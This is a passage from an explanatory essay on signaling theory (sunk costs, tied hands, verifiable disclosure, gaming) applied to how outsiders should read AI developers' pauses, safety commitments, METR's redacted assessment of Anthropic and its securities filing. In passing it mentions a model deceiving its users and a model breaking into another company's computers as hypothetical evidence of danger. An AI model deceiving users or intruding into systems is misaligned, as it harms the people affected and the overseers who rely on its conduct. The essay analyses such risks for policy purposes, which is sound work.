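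That assumption fails if the loss from war is 12 instead of 18. Fighting is then worth −7 to the unresolved state. Making the promise and fighting every challenge gives it an average payoff of 1.5, which is better than giving in. Both states therefore make the promise and keep it. Rivals learn nothing about which states were resolved to begin with, but the threat is credible because the promise has changed what the unresolved state will do. However, unresolved states now fight wars they would otherwise have avoided. This fits Fearon's general result that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war.

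In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it makes victory more likely, and that leaders can bluff with such a signal. Bluffing also becomes possible if leaders cannot create large enough penalties. In the example, a state that could create a penalty of only 3 would attract bluffers, and rivals would challenge it more often to test whether it was bluffing.

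### Installment and reducible costs

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in two ways. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, but bears an audience cost later and only if it backs down. Timing and dependence on later conduct can vary separately, which gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
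|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a military base in an ally's country |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base year after year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only after backing down | Publicly promising voters to defend the ally |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by following through | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |

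Real signals usually combine several of these. An AI company that halts its work, for example, has already lost some revenue and will lose more each month. The future losses are less certain, because a sender can often stop paying installments. Quek argues that this kind of signal may need a binding promise to support it.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that country X had threatened war over territory, and that its threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

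| Kind of cost | Credibility at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made threats more credible only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. With the other kinds of cost, threats that cost 2 were rated slightly less credible than free threats, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people take a small sacrifice as a sign that the sender would not make a large one. Even a high installment cost did not make threats clearly more credible than free ones.

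In the first column, where the cost is zero, the four threats differ only in wording, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have affected ratings more than the highest cost did in three of the four experiments. Comparisons along a row are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between rows.

### Whether receivers respond as senders expect

Deciding whether to yield to a threat is harder than rating it on a scale. An earlier study, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), tested that decision in a signaling game with real incentives. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts. But receivers were about as likely to yield whether or not the sender had paid, so the sacrifice did not have the effect that senders expected. Free threats worked surprisingly well, deterring 51% of receivers in an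 online version and 56% in a laboratory version.

Experienced politicians may pay more attention to costs. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament in which both kinds of signal affected judgments of resolve. The politicians differed a lot in how credible they found the signals, and these differences were more closely related to their general views on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. The same sacrifice may therefore persuade only some officials.

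The theory has less support from actual crises than its popularity suggests. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) collected the examples of sunk-cost signals in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. Quek also cites Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible.

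This doesn't show that sacrifices are uninformative. If governments rarely burn money, there are few cases that show how others would react. But the experiments make it risky to assume an audience will work out what a sacrifice implies.

### Rules adopted before the facts are known

A sender might avoid most of the expense of signaling by deciding in advance how to signal. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) study a state that adopts a public rule before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule specifies which visible action the state will take if it turns out to be resolved and which it will take if not. The state must follow the rule when it signals, but it can still choose whether to fight or give in.

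In the earlier example, a resolved state had to sacrifice at least 5, because unresolved states would copy any smaller sacrifice. A binding rule prevents copying, so the two actions only need to look different. If the smallest visible sacrifice is 1, the rule can require a resolved state to make it and an unresolved state to do nothing. Rivals learn exactly as much as before, but the resolved state gives up only a fifth as much.

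The rule with the lowest expected cost assigns the costly action to whichever type is less likely. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of being resolved. If resolved states bear the cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.8. If unresolved states bear it, the expected cost is 0.2, and rivals learn just as much, because a state that does nothing must be resolved. Under such a rule, a costly act can be a sign of weakness, which Sawada and colleagues call a *reversal of meaning*.

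A large enough audience cost is still better for the state than such a rule, because it deters rivals without the state having to give anything up. But when only small audience costs are possible, Sawada and colleagues find that the rule is better for the state and makes war less likely. This case may be more realistic, since the historical evidence for large audience costs is weak.

This depends on whether the rule is binding. Under the reversed rule, an unresolved state that disobeyed and did nothing would save 1 and gain another 5 on average by deterring rivals. The paper suggests that laws or automated systems could prevent this, and cites America's DEFCON levels of military readiness as a partial precedent because they link threat levels to preplanned actions. It leaves for future research the case where the state can sometimes change its plan after learning the facts.

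A published threshold for pausing AI development has the same structure. Suppose a developer agrees, before training a model, to stop work for a week if tests show that the model has some dangerous ability. A firm that saw no danger could easily take a week off, so a voluntary pause of that length would be weak evidence of danger. But if the rule binds, only a dangerous test result can start the pause, so even a short pause reveals the result. Continued work would show that the model had stayed below the threshold.

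By the logic of Sawada and colleagues, pausing on bad results makes sense while bad results are rare. If bad results became the usual outcome, it would be more efficient to require developers whose models passed to do something visible, such as a public demonstration for inspectors, and to treat the absence of a demonstration as a sign of danger.

A company's own policy rarely binds this tightly. After a worrying test, the company may want to reinterpret the result, raise the threshold or drop the rule. Unless a law or an outside tester prevents this, its published threshold is closer to a promise, and is only as credible as the penalty for breaking it.

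Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models outgrew the required safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. While those commitments stood, an outsider who trusted them could take continued training as some evidence that Anthropic didn't think its models had outgrown those measures. Continued training is now weaker evidence, because Anthropic might keep training even if it were worried. A future pause would be voluntary, so to be credible it would have to be costly enough to discourage imitation, or be supported by other evidence.

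In November 2026, the organizers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited its decision to drop the commitments. That criticism is an audience cost, but it wasn't large enough to prevent the change. People have reason to give less weight to similar promises that a company can revise by itself. They cannot infer from the decision that Anthropic had found a particular danger, since a company could also abandon such a rule because its rivals hadn't adopted one.

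### Costly signals in AI policy

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), the brief in which CSET defined costly signals, brought Quek's four categories into AI policy. Its examples included public commitments to test models (tied hands), investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs), and investments in more interpretable models (reducible costs). It also praised Anthropic for holding back an early version of its model Claude at the expense of possible revenue, and classed this as an installment cost.

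The categories help describe what a developer has given up, but they don't establish whether a less careful developer would have given up the same thing. For example, a firm unconcerned about safety might build a testing facility to improve its products or satisfy customers, so having one isn't necessarily good evidence of concern. The revenue lost by holding back a model is also hard for outsiders to estimate, because nobody can observe sales that didn't happen.

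In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the categories to a harder problem. If other governments fear that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to give it overwhelming dominance, they might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

Sunk costs work badly as signals here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to the United States whatever its intentions, and that an aggressive government expects another 30 from exploiting its dominance later. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 40. The aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice the restrained one made. Sunk costs are credible signals only if honest senders gain more than dishonest ones from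 being believed, and here they gain less. Installment costs have the same defect, because the government would incur them whether or not it later turned aggressive.

Promises face what Patell and Guest call the *power-shift problem*. A promise of restraint is credible only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. But a dominant country might have little to fear from others' disapproval, and its own voters might not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could also become trivial if AI made the country much richer. AI might therefore increase the reward for breaking the promise while removing the means of punishing it.

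The *type-shift problem* is that a sender's intentions can change, although signaling models usually assume that its type stays the same. A signal could accurately show that today's leaders favor restraint without showing what their successors will want. Even the same leaders might become more aggressive if dominance came within reach.

Both problems also apply to companies. A firm that made a promise as a small laboratory may see it differently when its next model could earn hundreds of billions of dollars, or when new managers are in charge. It could then break the promise even if the people who made it were sincere.

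Patell and Guest consider reducible costs the most promising of the four kinds. A government could place assets in escrow and recover them only if it showed restraint. Voters or foreign governments would not have to impose the penalty. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and governments have little experience with arrangements like this.

A more drastic option is to make the feared action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, a country might build AI systems that were unable to help threaten another country's survival, or would always refuse to. Developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would have to be sure the country had no secret unrestricted systems. Even a restricted system might contribute to research that led to dangerous weapons, or help build an unrestricted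 successor.

Patell and Guest still think restraint deserves consideration, because reassurance doesn't have to be complete. An adversary may already doubt that overwhelming dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it. If so, several imperfect signals could be enough to make a preventive war look like a worse gamble than not attacking.

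## Penalties for lying and evidence that can be checked

Sacrifices and promises convey a fact indirectly. A sender could instead state the fact outright if the penalty for lying were large enough or if the receiver could check the claim.

Kartik adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of the adviser and the official. The adviser now claims that the true risk, *t*, is some number *x*, and the penalty grows with the square of the lie:

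adviser's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)² + *k*(*x* − *t*)²

As before, *a* is the official's level of precaution and *b* is the adviser's bias. The weight *k* measures how heavy the penalty for lying is, and if *k* is zero, the adviser's message is cheap talk.

Suppose each risk leads to its own claim, *x*(*t*), so that the official can work out the risk from the claim. An adviser who knows that the risk is *t* but makes the claim for *s* loses (*s* − *t* − *b*)² + *k*(*x*(*s*) − *t*)². As with burned money, the derivative with respect to *s* must be zero when *s* equals *t*:

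*x*′(*t*) = *b* / [*k*(*x*(*t*) − *t*)]

Larger risks lead to larger claims, so the left side is positive. The right side is positive only if *x*(*t*) is greater than *t*, which means the adviser exaggerates. The official knows this and discounts the claim, so the exaggeration doesn't mislead anyone. But the adviser can't stop exaggerating, because the official would discount an honest claim too and underestimate the risk.

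Advisers with large risks to report run out of bigger claims. Kartik therefore finds that advisers make a different claim for each smaller risk, which reveals its size, while they all make the highest possible claim for the largest risks. The table shows the result for a bias of 0.25, at which cheap talk alone conveys no information.

| Weight of the penalty, *k* | Claim when the true risk is 0.1 | Risks the official can identify exactly | Official's remaining loss, compared with hearing nothing |
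|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uninformative | None | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | Below 0.12 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.26 | Below 0.66 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.16 | Below 0.90 | 0.1% |

When *k* is 1, an adviser who knows that the risk is 0.5 claims 0.74, and the official responds with 0.5. Every adviser who knows that the risk is above 0.66 claims 1, and the official responds with 0.83. The penalty nearly doubles the loss of the adviser who knows that the risk is 0.5, and that adviser would be better off if exact honesty were possible.

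A developer that gains from sounding calm instead pools the smallest risks, giving them all the same report. With the same bias and a *k* of 1, it would report "no significant risk" for the lowest third of the scale.

Kartik also compares listening to the adviser with letting the adviser decide, which is roughly the choice between making companies report their risks and letting them regulate themselves. With cheap talk, an official does better by letting the adviser decide whenever the bias is small enough for the adviser's words to be informative. Penalties can reverse this, and Kartik's calculations suggest that once *k* reaches 0.25, the official does better by listening, whatever the bias.

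### Labels and numbers

The official in Kartik's model knows what an honest report would look like. Often only the sender knows this, having measured the facts with a private model or checklist. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) calls this private reference point an *anchor* and assumes that a sender faces a penalty for reporting something different from it. For example, an auditor may find it hard to defend a rating far from the firm's internal score.

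Even a very small cost can then make reports reveal almost everything the sender knows, provided that reports have no upper limit. Senders exaggerate so much that the random differences between their anchors hardly matter compared with the differences between their claims. Senders bear the cost of this exaggeration and may end up worse off than if the receiver had ignored every report.

Bertomeu also considers a sender who combines a qualitative label, which is cheap talk, with an anchored number. An AI developer might call a risk "moderate" and give a score from an internal test. The label narrows the range, and the number shows roughly where the risk lies within it. This combination conveys more than either part alone when the sender's and receiver's interests differ moderately, but labels alone are better when their interests are close, because the labels are already precise and adding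 the number makes them coarser. Regulators who suspect a moderate bias therefore have a reason to ask for both.

### Why silence can reveal the truth

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) introduced models of *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can stay silent but cannot lie. These models are at the opposite extreme from cheap talk.

Suppose used cars are equally likely to be worth 10,000, 7,000 or 4,000 dollars, and every seller has a mechanic's report that they can show or hide but not forge. If all sellers hid their reports, buyers would pay the average, 7,000. The owner of a car worth 10,000 would gain by showing the report. Once those owners do, the remaining cars are worth 5,500 on average, so owners of cars worth 7,000 show their reports too. Buyers can then infer that any seller without a report has a car worth 4,000.

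Economists call this process *unraveling*. It reveals every car's quality, even though only two of the three kinds of seller show any evidence. Unlike the warranty in the earlier example, it costs the honest seller nothing.

Unraveling also limits how much a sender can conceal with a vague statement. If a seller proves only that a car is worth "at least 4,000", a skeptical buyer will assume it is worth exactly 4,000, because the owner of a better car would have proved more. Kartik shows that the same skepticism can work when lying is possible but carries a penalty.

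Unraveling fails if showing evidence is too expensive. If showing a report costs 2,000 dollars, the owner of the best car still shows it and keeps 8,000. The owner of the middling car would keep only 5,000, less than the 5,500 that buyers pay for a car without a report. The owners of the middling and worst cars therefore both stay silent, and buyers can't tell their cars apart.

Dye showed in 1985 that senders can also hide bad evidence by staying silent if the audience doesn't know whether they have any evidence. Suppose only half of the sellers of each kind of car have reports. Owners of the two better kinds show their reports if they have them, but some silent sellers have no report to show. Cars whose sellers show no report are worth 6,250 on average, so the owner of a car worth 4,000 gains 2,250 by hiding a bad report. A developer that hasn't tested a model for some danger is like a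 seller without a report. It may even prefer not to run the test, since it would then have no bad result to hide.

A naive receiver might treat silence as uninformative. A buyer who still pays 7,000 for a car without a report will overpay by 3,000 if every other seller has shown one.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested for this kind of mistake in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In a laboratory experiment, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. If unraveling were complete, only a sender who saw a 1 would have any reason to stay silent, so a receiver who heard nothing should guess 1.

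Senders reported favorable numbers but withheld less favorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would guess were accurate on average and closely related to what they withheld. Suppose receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. If senders with a 1 and senders with a 2 all stay silent, the average hidden number is 1.5, and receivers guess one point too high on average.

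Receivers were not skeptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Audiences of AI companies may have the same problem, since they rarely find out what a company concealed by staying silent. The experiment also made inference unusually easy, since receivers knew that every sender had a number to report.

### When evidence can replace sacrifice

If an AI developer could prove that its model was dangerous, it would not need to give up revenue to be believed. The proof would be convincing even if a firm that saw no danger could more easily afford to lose revenue, because that firm would have no such proof. The audience would also learn what the danger was, which they could not learn from the sacrifice alone. This is the appeal of asking a developer that pauses to publish its reasons.

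Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. The most convincing evidence that a model can help someone make a biological weapon might be the instructions it produced. A log of a successful cyberattack could help other attackers. The harm from publishing such evidence would fall largely on people outside the company.

Other evidence is commercially secret. Data showing that a company's research is accelerating may also show rivals how to accelerate theirs, so publishing it could harm the company and worsen the danger it was warning about. A firm's silence about such data is weak evidence of whether it is alarmed, because it has reasons to keep the data secret either way.

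Evidence can also be authentic but hard for outsiders to judge. A mechanic's report helps only a buyer who can understand it. A transcript of a model deceiving its users may reflect a lasting tendency or one unusual prompt, and a politician may be unable to tell which.

A trusted outsider can sometimes solve these problems by examining the evidence privately and publishing only a conclusion. The audience then has to trust the examiner instead of the company.

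### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took this role in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

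METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

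But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers."

It would be a mistake to apply the unraveling argument mechanically and assume that the hidden evidence was as bad as possible, because Anthropic would want to hide its training methods from rivals whether they were producing fast progress or slow. The redactions alone should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of the acceleration. METR's conclusion should change it more, since METR saw the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk freely.

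How much a reader's belief should change depends on whether METR would have published a different conclusion if the evidence had pointed the other way. Its record is encouraging. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

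The terms of access matter too. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether important findings depended on them. Anthropic had more control over an October review of a different section of the risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. A published review carries less information when the company could have blocked an unfavorable one. A heavily redacted report can therefore be better evidence than a complete one if readers know what the company could suppress.

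The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show what private access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

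The public statement may have been true, but it fit a factor of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. A fully skeptical reader would have assumed a figure close to 2, reasoning that a company with a more reassuring number would have published it. Jin, Luca and Martin's results suggest that many readers would not have made this inference.

Outsiders still cannot judge much of METR's reasoning because of the redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about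 it. Publishing everything might therefore leave experts divided.

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report. Legislators could then have experts check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals, if they kept it confidential.

### Anthropic's statement to investors

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended Form S-1 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company files a Form S-1 with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

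A false statement in such a document is much more expensive than one in a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one they needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an honest factual error. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, gives some idea of the sums involved. The company planned to sell about 801 million shares at 70 to 78 dollars each, which would raise 56 to 63 billion dollars before expenses.

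Securities law penalizes companies for lying in a prospectus, but the penalty does not verify their claims. The cover carries a warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." A court might examine a claim years later, but only if investors lost money and sued.

The law is also more lenient about expectations than about facts. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion is misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected AI to greatly accelerate its research, but weaker evidence that this would happen.

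The penalties are also uneven. Shareholders sue when the share price falls, so a company risks more by omitting a danger than by overstating it. Lawyers often advise companies to list every risk they can think of, because disclosing a risk helps them defend against later lawsuits. A cautious company might therefore declare that it had met a safety threshold when it was unsure. But this statement also implies that Anthropic's technology is improving quickly, which could attract investors. If the company didn't believe the statement, investors who had bought shares expecting rapid progress would have grounds to sue, so the law also gives some protection against exaggeration.

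The statement is less informative about the acceleration itself because METR had already published its estimate. Denying that the threshold applied would have been awkward for Anthropic, whatever it privately thought. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The filing doesn't show whether she was right, because the threshold applies even if the company only expects the acceleration and has not yet observed it.

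## When a costly act has several possible explanations

Anthropic's statement to investors could reflect fast progress, cautious lawyers or a wish to sell shares. A sacrifice can be just as ambiguous. In Spence's model, workers differ only in ability, so an employer can infer that anyone with enough education is able. If some less able workers had rich parents or enjoyed studying, they might get the same education, and the employer couldn't tell them apart from the able ones.

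### Muddled information

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study senders who differ in two hidden ways. A sender's *natural action* is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. Their *gaming ability* is how easily they can go beyond this to impress an observer. The observer wants to know the natural action but sees only what the sender actually does. For example, a search engine may be unable to tell whether a website looks relevant because it is relevant or because its owners are good at search engine optimization.

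A follow-up, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a simple formula:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *x* is the action the observer sees, *η* is the natural action and *γ* is gaming ability. The number *β* measures how strongly the observer rewards a larger action, and *m* measures how easily senders in general can inflate their actions.

Suppose *m* is 1 and the action is the length of a pause. A worried firm has a gaming ability of 1 and would pause for 4 weeks if nobody were watching. A nearly unworried firm would pause for only 1 week, but its gaming ability is 4 because it has little work to interrupt.

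| Public's reward for a longer pause, *β* | Worried firm's pause | Nearly unworried firm's pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 0.5 | 4.5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

The length of a pause shows which firm is more worried if the public ignores pauses, but both firms pause for 5 weeks if the public rewards pauses strongly. Frankel and Kartik show more generally that when stakes are higher, people's behavior reveals less about their natural actions and more about their gaming ability. In Spence's model, by contrast, a larger raise for able workers can lead them to get more education, but their education can still distinguish them from other workers.

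An observer can therefore learn more by promising to respond less. Suppose natural actions and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated, and *m* is still 1. An observer who takes every action at face value (*β* = 1) makes errors as large, on average, as one who ignores actions. If the observer keeps adjusting to the evidence, *β* settles at 0.68, and the average squared error falls to 32% of that level. Committing to a *β* of 0.59 would reduce it to 29%. The gain is small here but can be much larger in other cases. A regulator might promise only modest rewards for pausing, even though it would want to give larger ones once a firm had paused.

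Additional observers can make the problem worse. If investors also start to reward pauses, firms have another reason to pause for show, and regulators learn less from each pause.

Gaming does not always make a signal less useful. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studied a national exam in Brazil that began as a measure of school quality. Elite universities adopted it for admissions at different times, so similar students took it with low or high stakes. When the stakes rose, the score gap between private and public school students widened by about 10%, probably in part because wealthier students had more help preparing. But the correlations between scores and staying in college or graduating also rose, by roughly 10 to 30%. Preparation seems to have taught skills that were useful at college.

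Muddling is therefore harmless, or even helpful, when the ability to game a signal correlates with the trait the observer wants to detect. That seems unlikely for pauses, because a firm that can interrupt its work with little loss is no more likely than others to have a dangerous model.

### Good deeds with mixed motives

*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models people who do good deeds, such as giving to charity, because they care about the cause, want any material reward on offer, and want to look generous rather than greedy. Observers see only the combined effect of these motives.

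In the simplest case, people's concern for the cause is unrelated to their concern for money, and everyone cares equally about image. Observers then attribute this share of any extra motivation to concern for the cause:

share = 1 / (1 + *y*²*σ*ᵧ² / *σ*ₐ²)

Here *y* is the reward per unit contributed, *σ*ᵧ² is the variance in how much people care about money, and *σ*ₐ² is the variance in how much they care about the cause. If the two variances are equal, the share is 100% with no reward, 50% with a reward of 1 and 20% with a reward of 2. By the same logic, a pause that raised a company's stock price would be weaker evidence of concern than one that lowered it.

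Rewards can reduce good deeds by making them do less for a person's image. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Offering about 7 dollars reduced the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but the share was 53% when women could give the money to charity. Men's rates in the same three conditions were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole assume that women cared more than men about seeming compassionate, which would make the results fit their model.

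Publicity also creates suspicion, because some people care more about their image than others do. In one version of the model, once publicity is high, an eightfold increase only doubles the average reputational incentive to contribute, because observers learn a quarter as much from each contribution. A company that pauses quietly might be more convincing than one that holds a press conference, but fewer people would hear about it.

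### Senders who don't need to signal

Receivers often have other information about a sender, which can lead the strongest senders not to signal at all. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school*, call this *countersignaling*. In their example, low, medium and high types of job applicant are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types have good school grades, which they can mention for free. Low types would have to lie about their grades, at a cost of at least 300. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises high types, criticizes low types and is equally likely to praise or criticize a medium type.

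Suppose the employer believes that only medium types mention their grades. A medium type who mentions them gets 700, while one who stays quiet is equally likely to get 900 or 400, an average of 650. A high type gets 900 by staying quiet, since the boss's praise rules out a low type, but only 700 by mentioning grades. Low types gain nothing by lying. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and the pattern holds even if the boss misjudges a quarter of the high and low types.

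Feltovich and colleagues tested a similar game, mostly on undergraduates, and gave high types a small bonus for choosing good grades. In the last round, 92% of high types chose good grades when employers also saw a random test score, and 44% did when the score was informative. The theory predicts 100% and 0%. It also predicts that medium types always choose good grades, but only 72% did with the informative test. A computer played the employers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people recognize countersignaling.

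*False Modesty* extends the idea to evidence that senders can show or withhold. Lower types who meet a standard may disclose that they meet it, while higher types stay silent and rely on what the receiver already knows. Full unraveling, where every sender who meets the standard discloses it, is also an equilibrium, so silence may mean different things in different settings.

A developer with an excellent safety record might similarly skip a public pause because it expects inspectors to vouch for it, while a developer with an average record might pause so that nobody mistakes it for a careless one. A pause would then signal average care. But this requires outside information good enough to tell the most careful developers from the least careful, which the public rarely has.

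### What else could explain a pause

A developer could pause after a disappointing training run and cite safety, because safety is a more flattering explanation than failure. A failed run is also likely to produce a weaker and less dangerous model, so a pause for this reason would be evidence that the model is safer.

Scarce computing power is another possible reason for a pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The company had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A company short of capacity gives up less by pausing, because it can use the freed computing power to serve customers. This doesn't show that the safety concern was insincere.

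Legal exposure is harder to separate from danger as an explanation for a pause. If a firm's model has broken into another company's computers, the firm may stop work on its lawyers' advice, and the break-in may also be good evidence that the model is dangerous. But lawyers might recommend a pause after a minor incident too, if it would be expensive in court.

Some developers may be unusually cautious and pause over evidence that their rivals would dismiss. Their concern is sincere, but observers learn as much about the developer as about the model. Others may pause to persuade governments to adopt rules that hamper rivals. A rich company could afford safety tests that would ruin a small one, so it might treat the revenue lost during a pause as an investment.

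### How much a pause should change belief

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's model is dangerous. The developer would pause with a probability of 50% if the model were dangerous and 10% if it were safe. The likelihood ratio is 5, so by Bayes' rule a pause raises the observer's belief in danger to about 56%:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

If the developer doesn't pause, the observer's belief falls to about 12%:

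(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12

Now suppose disappointing training runs are common among developers with safe models, which raises their probability of pausing to 30%. A pause then raises belief only to about 29%.

The result is slightly different if the innocent reason is equally common among developers with dangerous models. Suppose a chip shortage forces 22% of all developers to pause, and the rest behave as in the original example. The probability of a pause is then 61% for a developer with a dangerous model and 30% for one with a safe model.

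| Innocent reasons for pausing | Belief in danger after a pause | Belief in danger without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 56% | 12% |
| Common among developers with safe models | 29% | 15% |
| Equally common among all developers | 34% | 12% |

The last row matches a result in Bénabou and Tirole's model. If circumstances force some people to contribute and observers can't tell who they are, contributors get less credit, but people who don't contribute look as bad as before. Similarly, a chip shortage makes a pause less informative, but continued work is as informative as before, because only developers who are free to choose can continue.

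The developer's cost affects these results only by changing the two probabilities of pausing. If a higher cost halved both, to 25% and 5%, a pause would still raise belief to 56%.

### Whether the developer is right

A developer that believes its model is dangerous can be mistaken. Suppose 20 of every 100 developers have dangerous models, and all 20 are alarmed. Misleading tests also alarm 16 of the 80 developers whose models are safe. Half of the alarmed developers pause, and nobody else does.

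A developer again has a 50% chance of pausing if its model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe, but now every pause is sincere. Of the 18 developers that pause, 10 have dangerous models, so an observer should still be only 56% confident that a developer that pauses has a dangerous model. The observer can be certain that the developer is alarmed and still be unsure whether its model is dangerous.

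A larger sacrifice can't fix this if the mistaken developers are as convinced as the others. It may show that a developer is very sure, but people have given away their savings because they were sure the world would end on a particular date. Whether a developer is right depends on its evidence and judgment, so better tests would help more. If they cut the number of false alarms from 16 to 4, a pause would raise belief to 83%.

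The number of developers also matters. Suppose ten developers all have safe models and each independently has a 10% chance of pausing. The chance that at least one pauses is 65%. A single pause in an industry with many developers may therefore show only that one developer is easier to alarm than the rest.

### What narrows the explanations

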